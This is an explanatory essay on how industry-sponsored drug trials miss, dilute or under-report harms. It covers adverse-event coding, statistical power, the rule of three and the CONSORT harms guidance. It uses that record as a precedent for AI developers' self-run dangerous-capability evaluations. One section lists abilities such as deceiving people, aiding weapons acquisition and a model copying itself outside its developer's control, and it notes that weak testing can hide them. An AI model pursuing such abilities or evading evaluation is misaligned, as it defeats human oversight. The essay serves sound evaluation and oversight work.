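# Underreported harms in sponsored drug trials as a precedent for dangerous capability testing in AI

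## How a sponsored trial records harm, and why AI testing is compared with it

The company that hopes to sell a new drug usually pays for the clinical trials that test it, and often designs the trials, runs them and analyses the results. The trials have to establish whether the drug works and what else it does to the people who take it. Researchers have checked companies' published accounts of these other effects against internal reports, court documents and later trials. In a number of cases, they found harms that the published articles had missed, described in milder terms or left out. In other cases, a company came under suspicion although it had reported correctly.

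Companies that build the most capable AI models now run tests with a similar structure. A company checks whether its model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and then publishes what it found. The company would also prefer to find nothing, and some people who work on AI safety now use drug trials as a precedent. To judge that precedent, it helps to know how a trial records harm, which involves a long series of small decisions.

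### The path of one adverse event

The sponsor of a trial is the company or institution responsible for starting, managing and financing it. The investigators, usually doctors, conduct the trial and see the participants. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of an international standard for running trials, defines an adverse event as any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. An adverse event counts as serious if it kills the person, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, leaves lasting disability or involves a birth defect. Seriousness therefore depends on the outcome more than on how bad the event feels, so a week of migraine at home is normally not a serious adverse event.

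A harm is an unwanted effect that the drug causes. Doctors can rarely tell from one patient whether the drug caused a headache or heart attack, since people on placebo have them too. Researchers therefore infer harm by comparing how often such events occur in each group of a trial, and the comparison is reliable only if the counts are accurate.

*Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) traces how a patient's experience becomes part of a count of adverse events. Suppose a woman in a trial starts getting headaches in her second week on the tablets. In some trials she can phone the investigator, but in others nobody hears about them until her next visit, which may be weeks away, and by then she may have forgotten them.

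At the visit, a general question about how she has been may not bring up the headaches, while a checklist with "headache" on it probably will. *Chapter 19* of the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for researchers who review trials, distinguishes active monitoring, which looks for events named in advance, from spontaneous reporting, which takes whatever participants and staff bring up (Peryer, Golder and colleagues, 2024). Active monitoring usually covers events that someone already suspects, so a harm that nobody foresaw can be recorded only through spontaneous reporting. Readers often cannot tell which method a trial used. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on how to report randomised trials, cites a review which found that 28% of 184 drug trials in leading journals gave no details of how they had collected data on harms.

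Next the investigator decides whether to write the headache down. Schroll and colleagues point out that investigators interpret what patients tell them and may filter it, especially when they believe the symptom is unrelated to the drug. The rules are stricter for serious adverse events, which the investigator must normally report to the sponsor immediately, with a judgement on whether the drug caused them. Under the European Medicines Agency text, the requirement for a headache depends on the protocol, the trial's written plan. A recorded headache goes on the case report form, which is used to send each participant's data to the sponsor.

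A coder who works for the sponsor then translates the investigator's words into a term from a standard dictionary. Most companies use MedDRA. When Schroll and colleagues wrote, it had more than 18,000 terms at the level where analysts usually count events. Choosing among them takes judgement, and in the only study Schroll and colleagues found that compared coders, two people working independently chose different terms for 12% of 260 events. If one patient's "headache" and another's "head pain" are coded under separate terms, neither count may look unusual.

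The event must also fall within a time window. Trials generally report only "treatment-emergent" events, those that began or got worse after treatment started. Many trials have a run-in period before the comparison begins, and if the woman mentioned a headache then, a later one of the same severity may not count as new. One group of researchers identified at least 26 ways of deciding which events are treatment-emergent. Depending on the method, the same test data produced from two to seven adverse events. Some analyses also stop counting events soon after a participant stops taking the drug.

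The sponsor tabulates the harms that remain on record and puts them in the clinical study report, a long document that describes the trial's methods and results in full. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E3 Structure and content of clinical study reports* sets out a single core format for all the regulators in the international scheme. Even in this report, broad categories can hide detail. A line for "gastrointestinal events", for example, may combine nausea with bleeding ulcers.

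Most doctors read the journal article, which is far shorter. *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers* (2016), also led by Schroll, examined seven trials of the weight-loss drug orlistat. The clinical study reports had 71 to 270 times as many pages as the matching articles. One article left out every adverse event that investigators had considered unrelated to the drug, and included the rest only if they were more common than 3%. Another used a 5% threshold. According to Peryer and colleagues' summary of the study, the articles included between 3% and 33% of the adverse events in the clinical study reports across the trials.

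Trial reports have to condense their data on harms, and a frequency cut-off has little effect on how common complaints like headache are reported. But it removes rare events, and severe harms are often rare. Leaving out events judged "unrelated" to the drug is harder to defend, because it replaces the comparison between groups that the trial was designed to make with one doctor's guess about one patient. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* strongly discourages thresholds for choosing which harms to report.

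### From counts to a result

In a hypothetical trial, researchers assign 5,000 people to a drug and 5,000 to a placebo, and look for episodes of severe depression. The numbers below are invented.

| Which episodes count | Drug group | Placebo group | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the trial ends (intention-to-treat) | 64 | 40 | 1.60 | 1.08 to 2.37 |
| Only those during treatment or within 14 days of stopping (on-treatment) | 36 | 30 | 1.20 | 0.74 to 1.94 |

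The relative risk is the proportion of people with an event in the drug group divided by the proportion in the placebo group. In the first row that is 1.28% divided by 0.80%, or 1.60, so people on the drug were 60% more likely to have an episode. That is about five extra episodes per thousand people. Many trials instead report a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur over time in the two groups, among people who have not yet had one. It accounts for when events happen and for participants being followed for different periods. A hazard ratio of 1.60 means that at any given moment the event rate on the drug is 1.6 times the rate on placebo.

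Both figures are estimates, and chance alone would shift them in a repeat of the trial. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of values compatible with the data. Over many similar studies, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. The interval in the first row lies wholly above 1, the value that means no difference, so the trial report would show a harm. The second interval includes 1, so a sponsor who published only that row could write that the drug did not significantly increase depression.

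Both rows describe the same people. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group to which the trial assigned them and counts their events to the end, which preserves the fairness of the random assignment. An on-treatment analysis stops counting a person's events shortly after they stop taking the tablets. This is reasonable if a drug's effects end when it leaves the body, because later events then only dilute the comparison. But people who start to feel low may stop taking the tablets for that reason, and an episode that a doctor diagnoses three weeks later is then not counted. In the invented trial, the on-treatment analysis leaves out 28 episodes in the drug group and only 10 in the placebo group.

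### What AI developers test for

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, gave an early and full account of the idea. Training can give a model abilities that its developer did not intend or foresee, and the paper lists nine to look for, including attacking computer systems, deceiving and manipulating people, helping to acquire weapons, building new AI systems, and copying itself and operating outside its developer's control. It considers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It treats whether a model is inclined to use such abilities as a separate question, and calls tests of that inclination alignment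 evaluations.

The tests take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, for example questions about laboratory procedures. In red-teaming, people try any method they can think of to get harmful help from the model. A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies are often randomised trials, which assign participants at random to use either the model or the ordinary tools.

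Shevlane and colleagues described testing by the developer itself, by outside researchers to whom it gives access, and by independent auditors. They thought that nothing could replace the developer's own testing, because its staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. They proposed that a developer that found worrying results should delay or pause training, withhold the model or restrict its release, or guard it more tightly against theft. They also thought testing should continue after release, since users find uses that nobody anticipated.

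McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that dangerous capability tests are a key part of developers' own safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Several leading developers publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, and cite them there to support claims about how risky the model is. For outside readers, the model report serves roughly the same purpose as a journal article in medicine.

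### Why a null result is the easier one to get

A sponsor has a commercial reason to measure a drug's benefit well, because it wants the two groups to differ and bears the cost if the trial fails. Missing data and imprecise measurement make a real difference harder to see, so the sponsor has to recruit enough patients, get them to take the tablets, measure the outcome accurately and keep track of everyone until the end.

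The sponsor hopes that the groups will not differ on harm, so the same carelessness now works in its favour. Suppose that staff in the invented trial never ask about mood and so miss half of the episodes in each group, without knowing who is taking what. The intention-to-treat counts fall from 64 and 40 to 32 and 20. The relative risk is still 1.60, but the confidence interval now runs from 0.92 to 2.79. Because that interval includes 1, the harm is no longer statistically significant, even though nobody has lied or hidden anything. Random coding errors also pull the estimate itself towards no difference, as Schroll and colleagues observe.

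Statisticians know the problem from non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, a basic weakness of this design is that poor conduct or departures from the protocol can make an inferior treatment pass, a danger that trials seeking to show superiority do not share in the same way.

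Peryer and colleagues warn reviewers that sponsors' trials often measure harm less carefully than benefit. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, add that trials before marketing are limited in size and duration and leave out high-risk patients, so they have little chance of detecting rare but serious events. None of this proves that sponsors intend to miss harms, since small trials are cheaper and excluding frail patients protects them. *The influence of stakeholder interests on safety outcome reporting in psychedelic research* argues that a company that wants to save costs may favour fewer participants, fewer assessments and less follow-up, and that adverse events then go unrecorded. This is an inference from companies' incentives, not a measurement of how often they act on them.

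The asymmetry holds for random error and missing data, but some kinds of carelessness produce differences where none exist. Trials tend to exaggerate a drug's benefits when patients or doctors know who is taking it. They can also exaggerate its harms, since a doctor may be quicker to withdraw a patient who complains of symptoms if the doctor knows that patient is on the drug.

A developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities is in a similar position to a sponsor that looks for harms in its own drug. Drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities, known as elicitation, takes good prompts, suitable tools, many attempts and sometimes further training. A capable model that is tested half-heartedly can score as low as an incapable model that is tested thoroughly. According to McCaslin and colleagues, readers of model reports often cannot tell whether a poor result reflects the model's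 limits, weak elicitation, or safeguards that the testers didn't try hard enough to get around. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, argues that one team's failure to draw out a capability does not show that other equally able teams would fail, and adds that a developer's staff have an obvious conflict of interest. Developers also have commercial reasons to show how capable their models are, which complicates the parallel.

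People within the field of AI evaluation also draw the comparison with medicine. STREAM, a proposed standard for what model reports should disclose, was published in August 2025 and written partly by people who build and run such evaluations. To explain why a standard is needed, McCaslin and colleagues cite Vioxx, the painkiller that Merck withdrew from the market, and write that the company purposely obscured worrying heart data for five years. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's research. They name medicine's CONSORT guidelines as an example of how reporting standards helped an established field. Like CONSORT, STREAM deals with reporting, and it states that it does not assess the quality of the underlying tests. A developer could therefore meet every one of its requirements with a clear and complete account of a weak test.

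## What a finding of no harm can show: the statistics

Even a fully reported trial may have had little chance of finding a harm. That chance depends on how many patients took part, how common the harm is and how many cases the staff recorded. A reader can estimate it with fairly simple arithmetic.

Most trial reports judge a difference between groups by its p value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug had no effect. By convention, a difference with a p value above 0.05 is "not significant", and researchers often call a trial with such a result "negative". *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman, 1995) objected that "negative" wrongly implies the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to find evidence of one.

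One of Altman's examples is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. It enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers calculated in their report that it needed 1,800. If the difference they considered worthwhile had existed, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, the same chance as if the treatments had not differed at all. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

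### Why power for harms is low

The trial in Altman's example was too small for the outcome it was meant to measure. Trials are usually even worse at detecting harms, because researchers choose a trial's size to detect the benefit they hope to show, and many serious harms are much rarer than that benefit.

Suppose a company expects its drug to cut relapses from 40% of patients to 30%. About 350 patients per group give the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the drug works that well. If the drug also raises the risk of some serious harm from 1% to 2%, the same trial has only about 19% power to detect it. For 80% power the company would need about 2,300 patients per group, and for a harm that rises from 0.1% to 0.2% it would need about 23,500. (These figures, like those below, use the standard approximation for a two-sided test at the 5% level.)

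### When no events occur

For a very rare harm, the count may be zero. A simple formula gives the highest true rate that is still compatible with that. If each patient has a probability p of the event, the probability that one patient escapes it is 1 − p, and the probability that all n patients escape it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper limit is the value of p that leaves only a 5% chance of seeing no events:

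(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

*If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) set out the rule for doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) used it to check the claims of surgeons who reported no disasters. No patient in several published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations had lost a limb or died because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The rule is a good approximation for more than about 30 patients, and even with 20 it gives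 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

The rule assumes that the staff record every event. If they record only a share s of events, the upper limit rises to 3/(s × n). For example, if they record 30% of liver failures, a trial of 1,000 patients with no recorded case is compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 100.

### What missed and unrelated events do

For events that also occur on placebo, the comparison between groups matters more than the upper limit. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group, and 2% of those on the drug and 1% of those on placebo have a certain event. If the staff record the same share s of events in each group and add no false ones, s cancels and the relative risk stays at 2, as it stayed at 1.60 in the invented depression trial. But the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 per thousand to s × 10 per thousand.

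CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias*, a teaching page for clinical researchers, credits the general result to a 1977 paper by Copeland. But statistical power falls when events go unrecorded, because it depends on the number of recorded events. A trial of 1,000 patients per group that records 30% of events has about the same power as a trial of 300 per group that records them all.

Unrelated events have a different effect. They can enter the count through the broad categories that some reports use. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give the formula. They wrote it for studies of insurance databases, but the algebra is the same for a trial:

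recorded risk = true risk × sensitivity + (1 − true risk) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of true events that the study records, and specificity is the share of people without the event whom it records as not having had it. The second term, which covers false positives, adds almost the same amount to the recorded risk in both groups, which pulls a relative risk above 1 down towards 1. The last two rows of the table assume that the study records 2% of patients without the event as having had it.

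| What the trial records | Expected count, drug and placebo | Relative risk | Power | Probability that the drug doubles the risk, after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every true event | 20 and 10 | 2.0 | 45% | 37% |
| 30% of true events | 6 and 3 | 2.0 | 17% | 47% |
| Every true event, plus unrelated ones | 40 and 30 | 1.33 | 22% | 45% |
| 30% of true events, plus unrelated ones | 26 and 23 | 1.12 | 7% | 49% |

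All four rows assume that staff record the same share of events in both groups. If they recorded 30% of events on the drug and 60% on placebo, the expected number of recorded events would be six in each group, and the estimated risk would be the same in both even though the drug doubles the true risk. The 30% figure is only an illustration, but researchers have tested how much the recorded share depends on how staff question patients.

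### How much a null result should change a reader's mind

The last column of the table treats the trial as a diagnostic test for harm. As Ii and colleagues explain, doctors can describe the strength of a test by a likelihood ratio, the number by which its result multiplies the odds of disease. For a negative test, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. In a trial, power takes the place of sensitivity. Specificity is 95%, because a harmless drug gives a non-significant result 95% of the time. So for a null result:

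likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / 0.95

odds of harm afterwards = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

A reader who thinks the drug is equally likely to double the risk or have no effect starts with odds of 1. With full recording, the likelihood ratio for a null result is 0.55/0.95, or 0.58, which lowers the probability that the drug doubles the risk from 50% to 0.58/1.58, or about 37%. With 30% of events recorded, the ratio is 0.83/0.95, or 0.87, and the probability falls only to 47%. A null result from a trial with 80% power would have lowered it to 17%. In Altman's example of the trial with 5% power, the ratio is exactly 1, so the null result should not have changed anyone's mind about the difference the trial was meant to detect.

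How much a null result lowers the probability of harm also depends on the size of the harm. If a reader starts with a 50% probability that the drug triples the risk, a null result lowers that probability to about 10% when all events are recorded, but only to about 38% when 30% are recorded.

This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant, and the counts can support a different conclusion. If the fully recorded trial ends with 18 events on the drug and 10 on placebo, the p value is about 0.13, so the sponsor can correctly report no significant difference. But about two thirds of the events should fall in the drug group if the drug doubles the risk, and about half if it has no effect. A split of 18 to 10 is three times as likely if the drug doubles the risk as if it has no effect, which raises the probability of a doubled risk from 50% to about 75%. A split of 10 to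 10 would have lowered it to about 24%, but a report that gives only "not significant" doesn't distinguish between the two results.

### What published trials do

*Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) examines how researchers handle these problems in practice. It covers 184 reports of drug trials published between September 2015 and September 2016 in four leading medical journals (the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*). Every trial's main outcome was a measure of benefit. Slightly more than half of the trials had some industry funding, so the findings describe the habits of trial researchers generally, not only those of companies.

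The median trial had 556 participants. If half of them took the drug and none had a particular event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, by the rule of three.

In 47% of the reports, the researchers gave p values for differences in adverse events, although, according to Phillips and colleagues, the trials lacked the power for such tests. In one of these trials, patients took either clopidogrel, a drug against blood clots, or a placebo after doctors had closed a hole in their hearts. Fourteen patients (16.7%) on clopidogrel and 19 (21.8%) on placebo had at least one adverse event (p = 0.44), and the report concluded that there was no significant increase in adverse events. The confidence interval ran from 17 percentage points fewer patients with an event on clopidogrel to nearly 7 points more. Phillips and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had only 13% power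 to detect the difference it observed. The interval is a more useful basis for criticism than this power figure, because power calculated for an observed difference follows almost directly from the p value and adds little to it.

The 47% also needs some caution. Phillips and colleagues calculated power only for this example, and their sample included trials with many thousands of participants, which may have had enough power to detect differences in common events. For rare events, their criticism applies to nearly any trial of ordinary size. They also found that many reports used phrases such as "well tolerated", often based on these tests.

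Researchers also left out information on repeated events. In 84% of the reports, they counted only how many patients had at least one event. If 100 people in each group of a trial get headaches, once on placebo but every week on the drug, this count shows no difference between the groups. These journals probably publish better reports than most, as Phillips and colleagues point out, so practice elsewhere may well have been worse.

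The sample is now about a decade old, but Phillips and Cornelius (2025), who co-wrote the review, write in *Trials special series* that the analysis of harms is "rudimentary" and has "seen minimal change" while other parts of trial design and analysis have progressed rapidly. This is an expert judgement in an editorial, without a new count of trials. The remedies they mention include time-to-event methods, such as the hazard ratio. If many people on the drug leave the trial early, they have less time to have a recorded event, so a simple percentage makes the drug look safer than it is.

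### The opposite problem, false alarms

Researchers have good reason not to treat every imbalance in adverse events as a harm. According to *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* (de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024), a single trial can produce several hundred adverse events that nobody specified in advance. If a harmless drug goes through 200 independent tests at the 5% level, about ten will be significant by chance, half of them to the drug's disadvantage. Very rare events produce fewer false alarms because they can hardly reach significance. A sponsor can therefore dismiss an isolated significant result as chance, and will often be right.

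The usual correction, called Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a p value must fall below 0.00025. In the example with rates of 2% and 1%, this reduces the power from 45% to about 3%. Only three of the 184 reports that Phillips and colleagues reviewed in 2019 made any adjustment for multiple tests. Full correction would have left most trials almost unable to find a harm, so it is understandable that the other reports skipped it. The better criticism is that they used significance tests to look for harms at all.

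De Abreu Nunes and colleagues recommend treating the search as signal detection, flagging events for further study without giving a final verdict on safety. In *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius (2020) found 73 proposed methods in 44 articles. Industry authors wrote 20 of those articles without outside partners.

The simplest change is to report an estimate with its confidence interval. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls for an interval or similar measure of precision for every primary and secondary outcome. For outcomes that either happen or do not, it calls for both absolute and relative effects. Both are useful because missed events shrink the absolute difference, while unrelated events mainly distort the relative risk. In the 2019 review, only about a fifth of reports gave a difference between groups with an interval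 for any adverse event.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the sponsor. Before the trial, the sponsor names the largest acceptable increase in harm, called the margin. The sponsor can claim success only if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. Small trials have wide intervals, so the sponsor no longer gains by running one. With 1,000 patients per group and ten events in each, the interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.4 to 2.4, so the sponsor could not rule out a doubling of the risk.

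Missed events can still let a harmful drug pass the test if the margin is absolute. Suppose the drug causes 10 extra events per thousand patients, the trial has 2,000 patients per group, and the staff record 30% of events. They would expect to record 12 events on the drug and 6 on placebo, a difference of 3 per thousand with an interval from about −1 to 7. The drug would pass a margin of 10 extra events per thousand, although it causes that many. On the relative scale, the same counts give an interval from about 0.75 to 5.3, which would fail any sensible margin. The method also requires someone to name the harm in advance.

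For unexpected events, some statisticians use the fact that related harms tend to occur together. Of the 18 methods of this kind that de Abreu Nunes and colleagues found, 11 are Bayesian, meaning they combine the data with starting assumptions to give a probability of harm. Berry and Berry proposed an early one in 2004. Their model groups events by body system and estimates them jointly. If palpitations, chest pain and heart failure are all somewhat more common on the drug, each increase makes the others more credible, while the model moves its estimate for an isolated increase towards no difference. The model then gives the probability that each event is more common on the drug than on placebo.

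The other seven methods keep p values but limit false alarms. One, also from 2004, is by Mehrotra and Heyse, who worked at Merck. It uses the groups to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged events that are false alarms. This standard is looser than Bonferroni's, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, so the method misses fewer real harms.

De Abreu Nunes and colleagues know of no evidence that researchers use the specialised methods in practice, which they attribute partly to a lack of awareness and guidance. The grouped methods also depend on how coders classify events. If coders put the symptoms of one harm under several body systems, a model that groups events by system cannot connect them. No method can recover an event that staff never recorded, although pooling several trials can make up some of the lost power.

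## Surveys of published trial reports, before and after the CONSORT guidance on harms

To judge a null harm result, a reader needs to know how staff asked about symptoms, how many people had each event and how many people the count covers. Researchers check whether journal articles report these facts by going through a few hundred articles with a list of questions and counting the answers.

Ioannidis and Lau (2001), in *Completeness of safety reporting in randomized trials*, surveyed safety reporting in 192 drug trials before any detailed guideline on reporting harms existed. They took the trials from large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, in seven areas of medicine. The areas ranged from HIV treatment and clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks to antibiotics for sinusitis, according to AHRQ (2001), the US health research agency that supported the work. Each trial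 had at least 100 patients, and together they had about 130,000.

The severity of clinical adverse events was adequately defined in 39% of the articles and partly defined in another 11%. For abnormal laboratory results, such as signs of liver damage, the figures were 29% and 8%. Severity matters because "headache" can mean a mild ache or pain that incapacitates a patient for days. Three quarters of the articles gave the number of patients in each group who stopped treatment because of toxicity, but only 46% gave the specific reasons.

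The median article devoted 0.3 of a page to harms, about as much as to the authors' names and affiliations. Length is a crude measure, however, since a good table can fit into a third of a page. Articles that reported a statistically significant benefit devoted a slightly smaller share of their results section to harms than other articles did. That difference only just reached significance (p = 0.047), so it is weak evidence that favorable results reduce the space given to harms.

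Ioannidis and Lau counted missing facts without checking whether those facts were unfavourable. Authors who don't explain why patients stopped treatment may have nothing to hide, but their readers can't tell whether those patients had a rash or liver failure.

### The 2004 recommendations

CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a checklist for trial reports, with a diagram that tracks how many participants enter and leave at each stage. The first version appeared in 1996 and dealt mainly with benefits. In the 2001 revision, one of the 22 items dealt with adverse events.

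In *Better Reporting of Harms in Randomized Trials*, Ioannidis, Evans and colleagues (2004) added ten recommendations on harms to the CONSORT checklist. They developed these with journal editors and other experts at a meeting in Quebec, which Merck and Abbott helped to fund. One co-author worked for the US Food and Drug Administration.

Two of the recommendations are that authors who collected data on harms should say so in the title or abstract, and again in the introduction. Ioannidis and colleagues had searched the titles of about 375,000 records in a register of trials and found "efficacy" in 55,374 titles but "harm" in only five relevant ones.

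Three more recommendations concern methods. Authors should define the adverse events they recorded, explain how they collected and attributed them, and describe how they planned to code and analyse them. Ioannidis and colleagues use stomach ulcers to show how much the method of collection matters. Trials that compared newer anti-inflammatory painkillers with older ones reported more than ten times as many ulcers as trials that had compared the older ones with placebo. In the newer trials, doctors regularly examined participants' stomachs with an endoscope and used a more sensitive definition of an ulcer. A company selling a painkiller that is easier on the stomach has good reason to look for ulcers in people taking a competitor's drug.

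Four recommendations cover the results. For each group, authors should give the number of people who withdrew because of harms, the number of people in each analysis, and the absolute risk of each type of event by severity and seriousness. They should also describe any subgroup analyses. The last recommendation is to discuss benefits and harms in a balanced way.

Ioannidis and colleagues also listed eleven common bad practices. The first is using phrases such as "generally well tolerated". Others include lumping all adverse events into one total, reporting only those with a p value below 0.05, and calling a difference significant or not without giving the counts. They considered plain counts perfectly appropriate, given the low statistical power of most trials to detect harms, and did not want more significance tests.

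An invented trial of a blood pressure drug, with 300 people on the drug and 300 on placebo, shows how much a vague report can leave out. The sponsor could write:

> The drug was generally well tolerated. Most adverse events were mild, and the frequency of headache did not differ significantly between the groups.

An author who followed the recommendations would write something like this:

> At weeks 2, 6 and 12, staff who did not know each participant's treatment asked about headache, dizziness and fainting from a printed list, then about any other problems. They recorded events from the first dose until 30 days after the last. The analysis includes all 600 participants. Headache affected 45 of 300 people on the drug (15%), who had 112 episodes, and 30 of 300 on placebo (10%), who had 41 (relative risk 1.50, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 2.31). Six people on the drug and one on placebo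 had severe headaches. Twelve people on the drug stopped treatment because of adverse events, nine of them because of headache. Four people on placebo stopped, one because of headache. Two people on the drug and one on placebo went to hospital after fainting. Nobody died. The online supplement lists all other events.

Both paragraphs describe the same trial accurately, and the difference in headache is not significant. But only the second shows that people on the drug had nearly three times as many episodes, and that nine of them stopped treatment because of headaches. It also gives other researchers the counts they would need to include the trial in a pooled analysis.

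### Harms move into the main checklist

The 2004 extension was a separate document, and few journals mentioned it in their instructions to authors. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues therefore put the harms guidance into the main checklist in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (2023). They developed the changes through a two-round online survey, with 211 and then 92 respondents, and an 18-person meeting that included patient representatives, industry staff and regulators.

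They modified 13 existing items, mostly by adding the words "benefits and harms". The item on blinding, for example, now covers whether the people who assessed harms knew who was taking what. They also added three new items:

- Authors should describe whether and how they identified outcomes that they had not specified in advance, and any criteria they used to select among them.
- If authors leave an outcome out of the article, they should explain why and tell readers where to find the data.
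- If no harms occurred, authors should report zero events.

The last item matters because readers can apply the rule of three only if they know that the count was zero. If an article doesn't mention liver failure, readers can't tell whether no patient had it or nobody checked for it.

Junqueira and colleagues also disagreed with earlier advice to concentrate on the most clinically important harms, because authors would have to decide which harms are important and might do so after seeing the results. Since a journal article has little room for hundreds of different adverse events, they recommended summarising the harms in the article and putting the complete data in a supplement. They also advised against the word "safe", which can imply that a drug causes no harm, and against "side effect", which the patient representatives thought played harms down.

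The current general checklist incorporates much of this. The 2010 version mentioned harms in two items, one of which covered "all important harms or unintended effects in each group". *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* mentions them in six, including those on objectives, statistical methods and dates of follow-up. A new item covers how the researchers defined and assessed harms, and whether they did so systematically. The results item no longer includes the word "important", so it now covers all harms. But the 2025 checklist has no separate lines for zero events or omitted outcomes, so an author who reads only the checklist could overlook them.

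### Whether reporting improved

*Time to improve the reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials* (Junqueira, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) combined 13 reviews whose authors had scored trial reports against the 2004 recommendations. The table compares 552 trials published up to 2004 with as many as 1,201 later ones.

| Recommendation | Trials up to 2004 | Later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harms in the title or abstract | 47% | 54% |
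| Mention harms in the introduction | 34% | 35% |
| List and define the adverse events | 29% | 40% |
| Explain how staff collected information on harms | 45% | 44% |
| Describe the plan for analysing harms | 37% | 31% |
| Give withdrawals due to harms for each group | 45% | 53% |
| Give the number of people in each analysis | 42% | 54% |
| Give absolute risks by group and type of event | 49% | 69% |
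| Describe subgroup analyses of harms | 9% | 13% |
| Discuss benefits and harms in a balanced way | 56% | 58% |

Reporting of absolute risks improved the most. Reporting of how staff collected information on harms did not improve, and reporting of analysis plans got worse. A reader who doesn't know how staff looked for harms can learn little from a null result, such as a count of zero or similar counts in both groups.

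These figures can't show how much the 2004 guidance achieved, as Junqueira and colleagues acknowledge. The two columns contain different kinds of trials, and five of the reviews covered only the later period. Suppose authors define their adverse events in 70% of cancer trials and 30% of surgical trials. If the share of cancer trials in the sample rises from half to three quarters, the overall figure rises from 50% to 60%, even though reporting hasn't changed in either field.

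Other things changed in the same years. Many journals adopted the main CONSORT checklist, and its diagram of participants may be why more articles reported withdrawals and the number of people in each analysis. Researchers' training and funders' requirements may have changed too. The reviewers also did not all score the same way, and whether a discussion is "balanced" is partly a matter of opinion. Many of the trials published in 2005 or 2006 had presumably collected their data before the guidance appeared, so their authors could only have changed the write-up.

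Surveys can instead compare journals that endorse CONSORT with those that don't over the same period. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* covers 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery. The median trial met 37% of the harms checklist in endorsing journals and 32% in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because better-run journals may both endorse checklists and attract better trials. A convincing test would require randomly assigning some journals to enforce the checklist.

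### Recent surveys

Problems with harms reporting persisted after 2004, even in leading general medical journals. Reuters Health (2009) covered a French team's review of 133 trials that six of these journals had published in 2006. Of the articles, 18% did not give numbers of adverse events for each group.

More recent surveys mostly cover one disease or type of drug. *Adverse events reporting in phase 3 oncology clinical trials of checkpoint inhibitors* examines 46 large trials of cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Only 35% of the articles included adverse events that affected fewer than 10% of patients, and only 30% reported when events began.

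Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of the harms from randomized controlled trials for psoriasis*, scored 187 trials published between January 2020 and July 2025. They gave one point for each of 12 core items based on the 2022 guidance. The median score was 6, and only three trials scored 12. Fewer than half of the trials met eight of the items. Authors graded the severity of adverse events in 74% of trials, but they identified who had assessed the events in only 42%, named the types of serious adverse event in 39% and gave the timing of events in 20%. In 34 trials, they reported no specific adverse events.

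The scores are an imperfect guide to quality. Yang and colleagues gave a point for any statistical comparison of adverse events between groups, regardless of its statistical power. They also excluded 151 of 379 possibly relevant papers because they could not get the full text, and those papers may have been better or worse than the rest.

Yang and colleagues also compared trials from 2020 to 2022 with trials from 2023 to 2025 and found no significant improvement on any item. The share of trials that identified who had assessed the adverse events fell by 19 percentage points (p = 0.008). With twelve items compared, this could well be chance, and it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The comparison also came too early to test the new guidance fairly. Some articles in the later group were published before the guidance appeared in April 2023, and many others must report trials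 planned years earlier.

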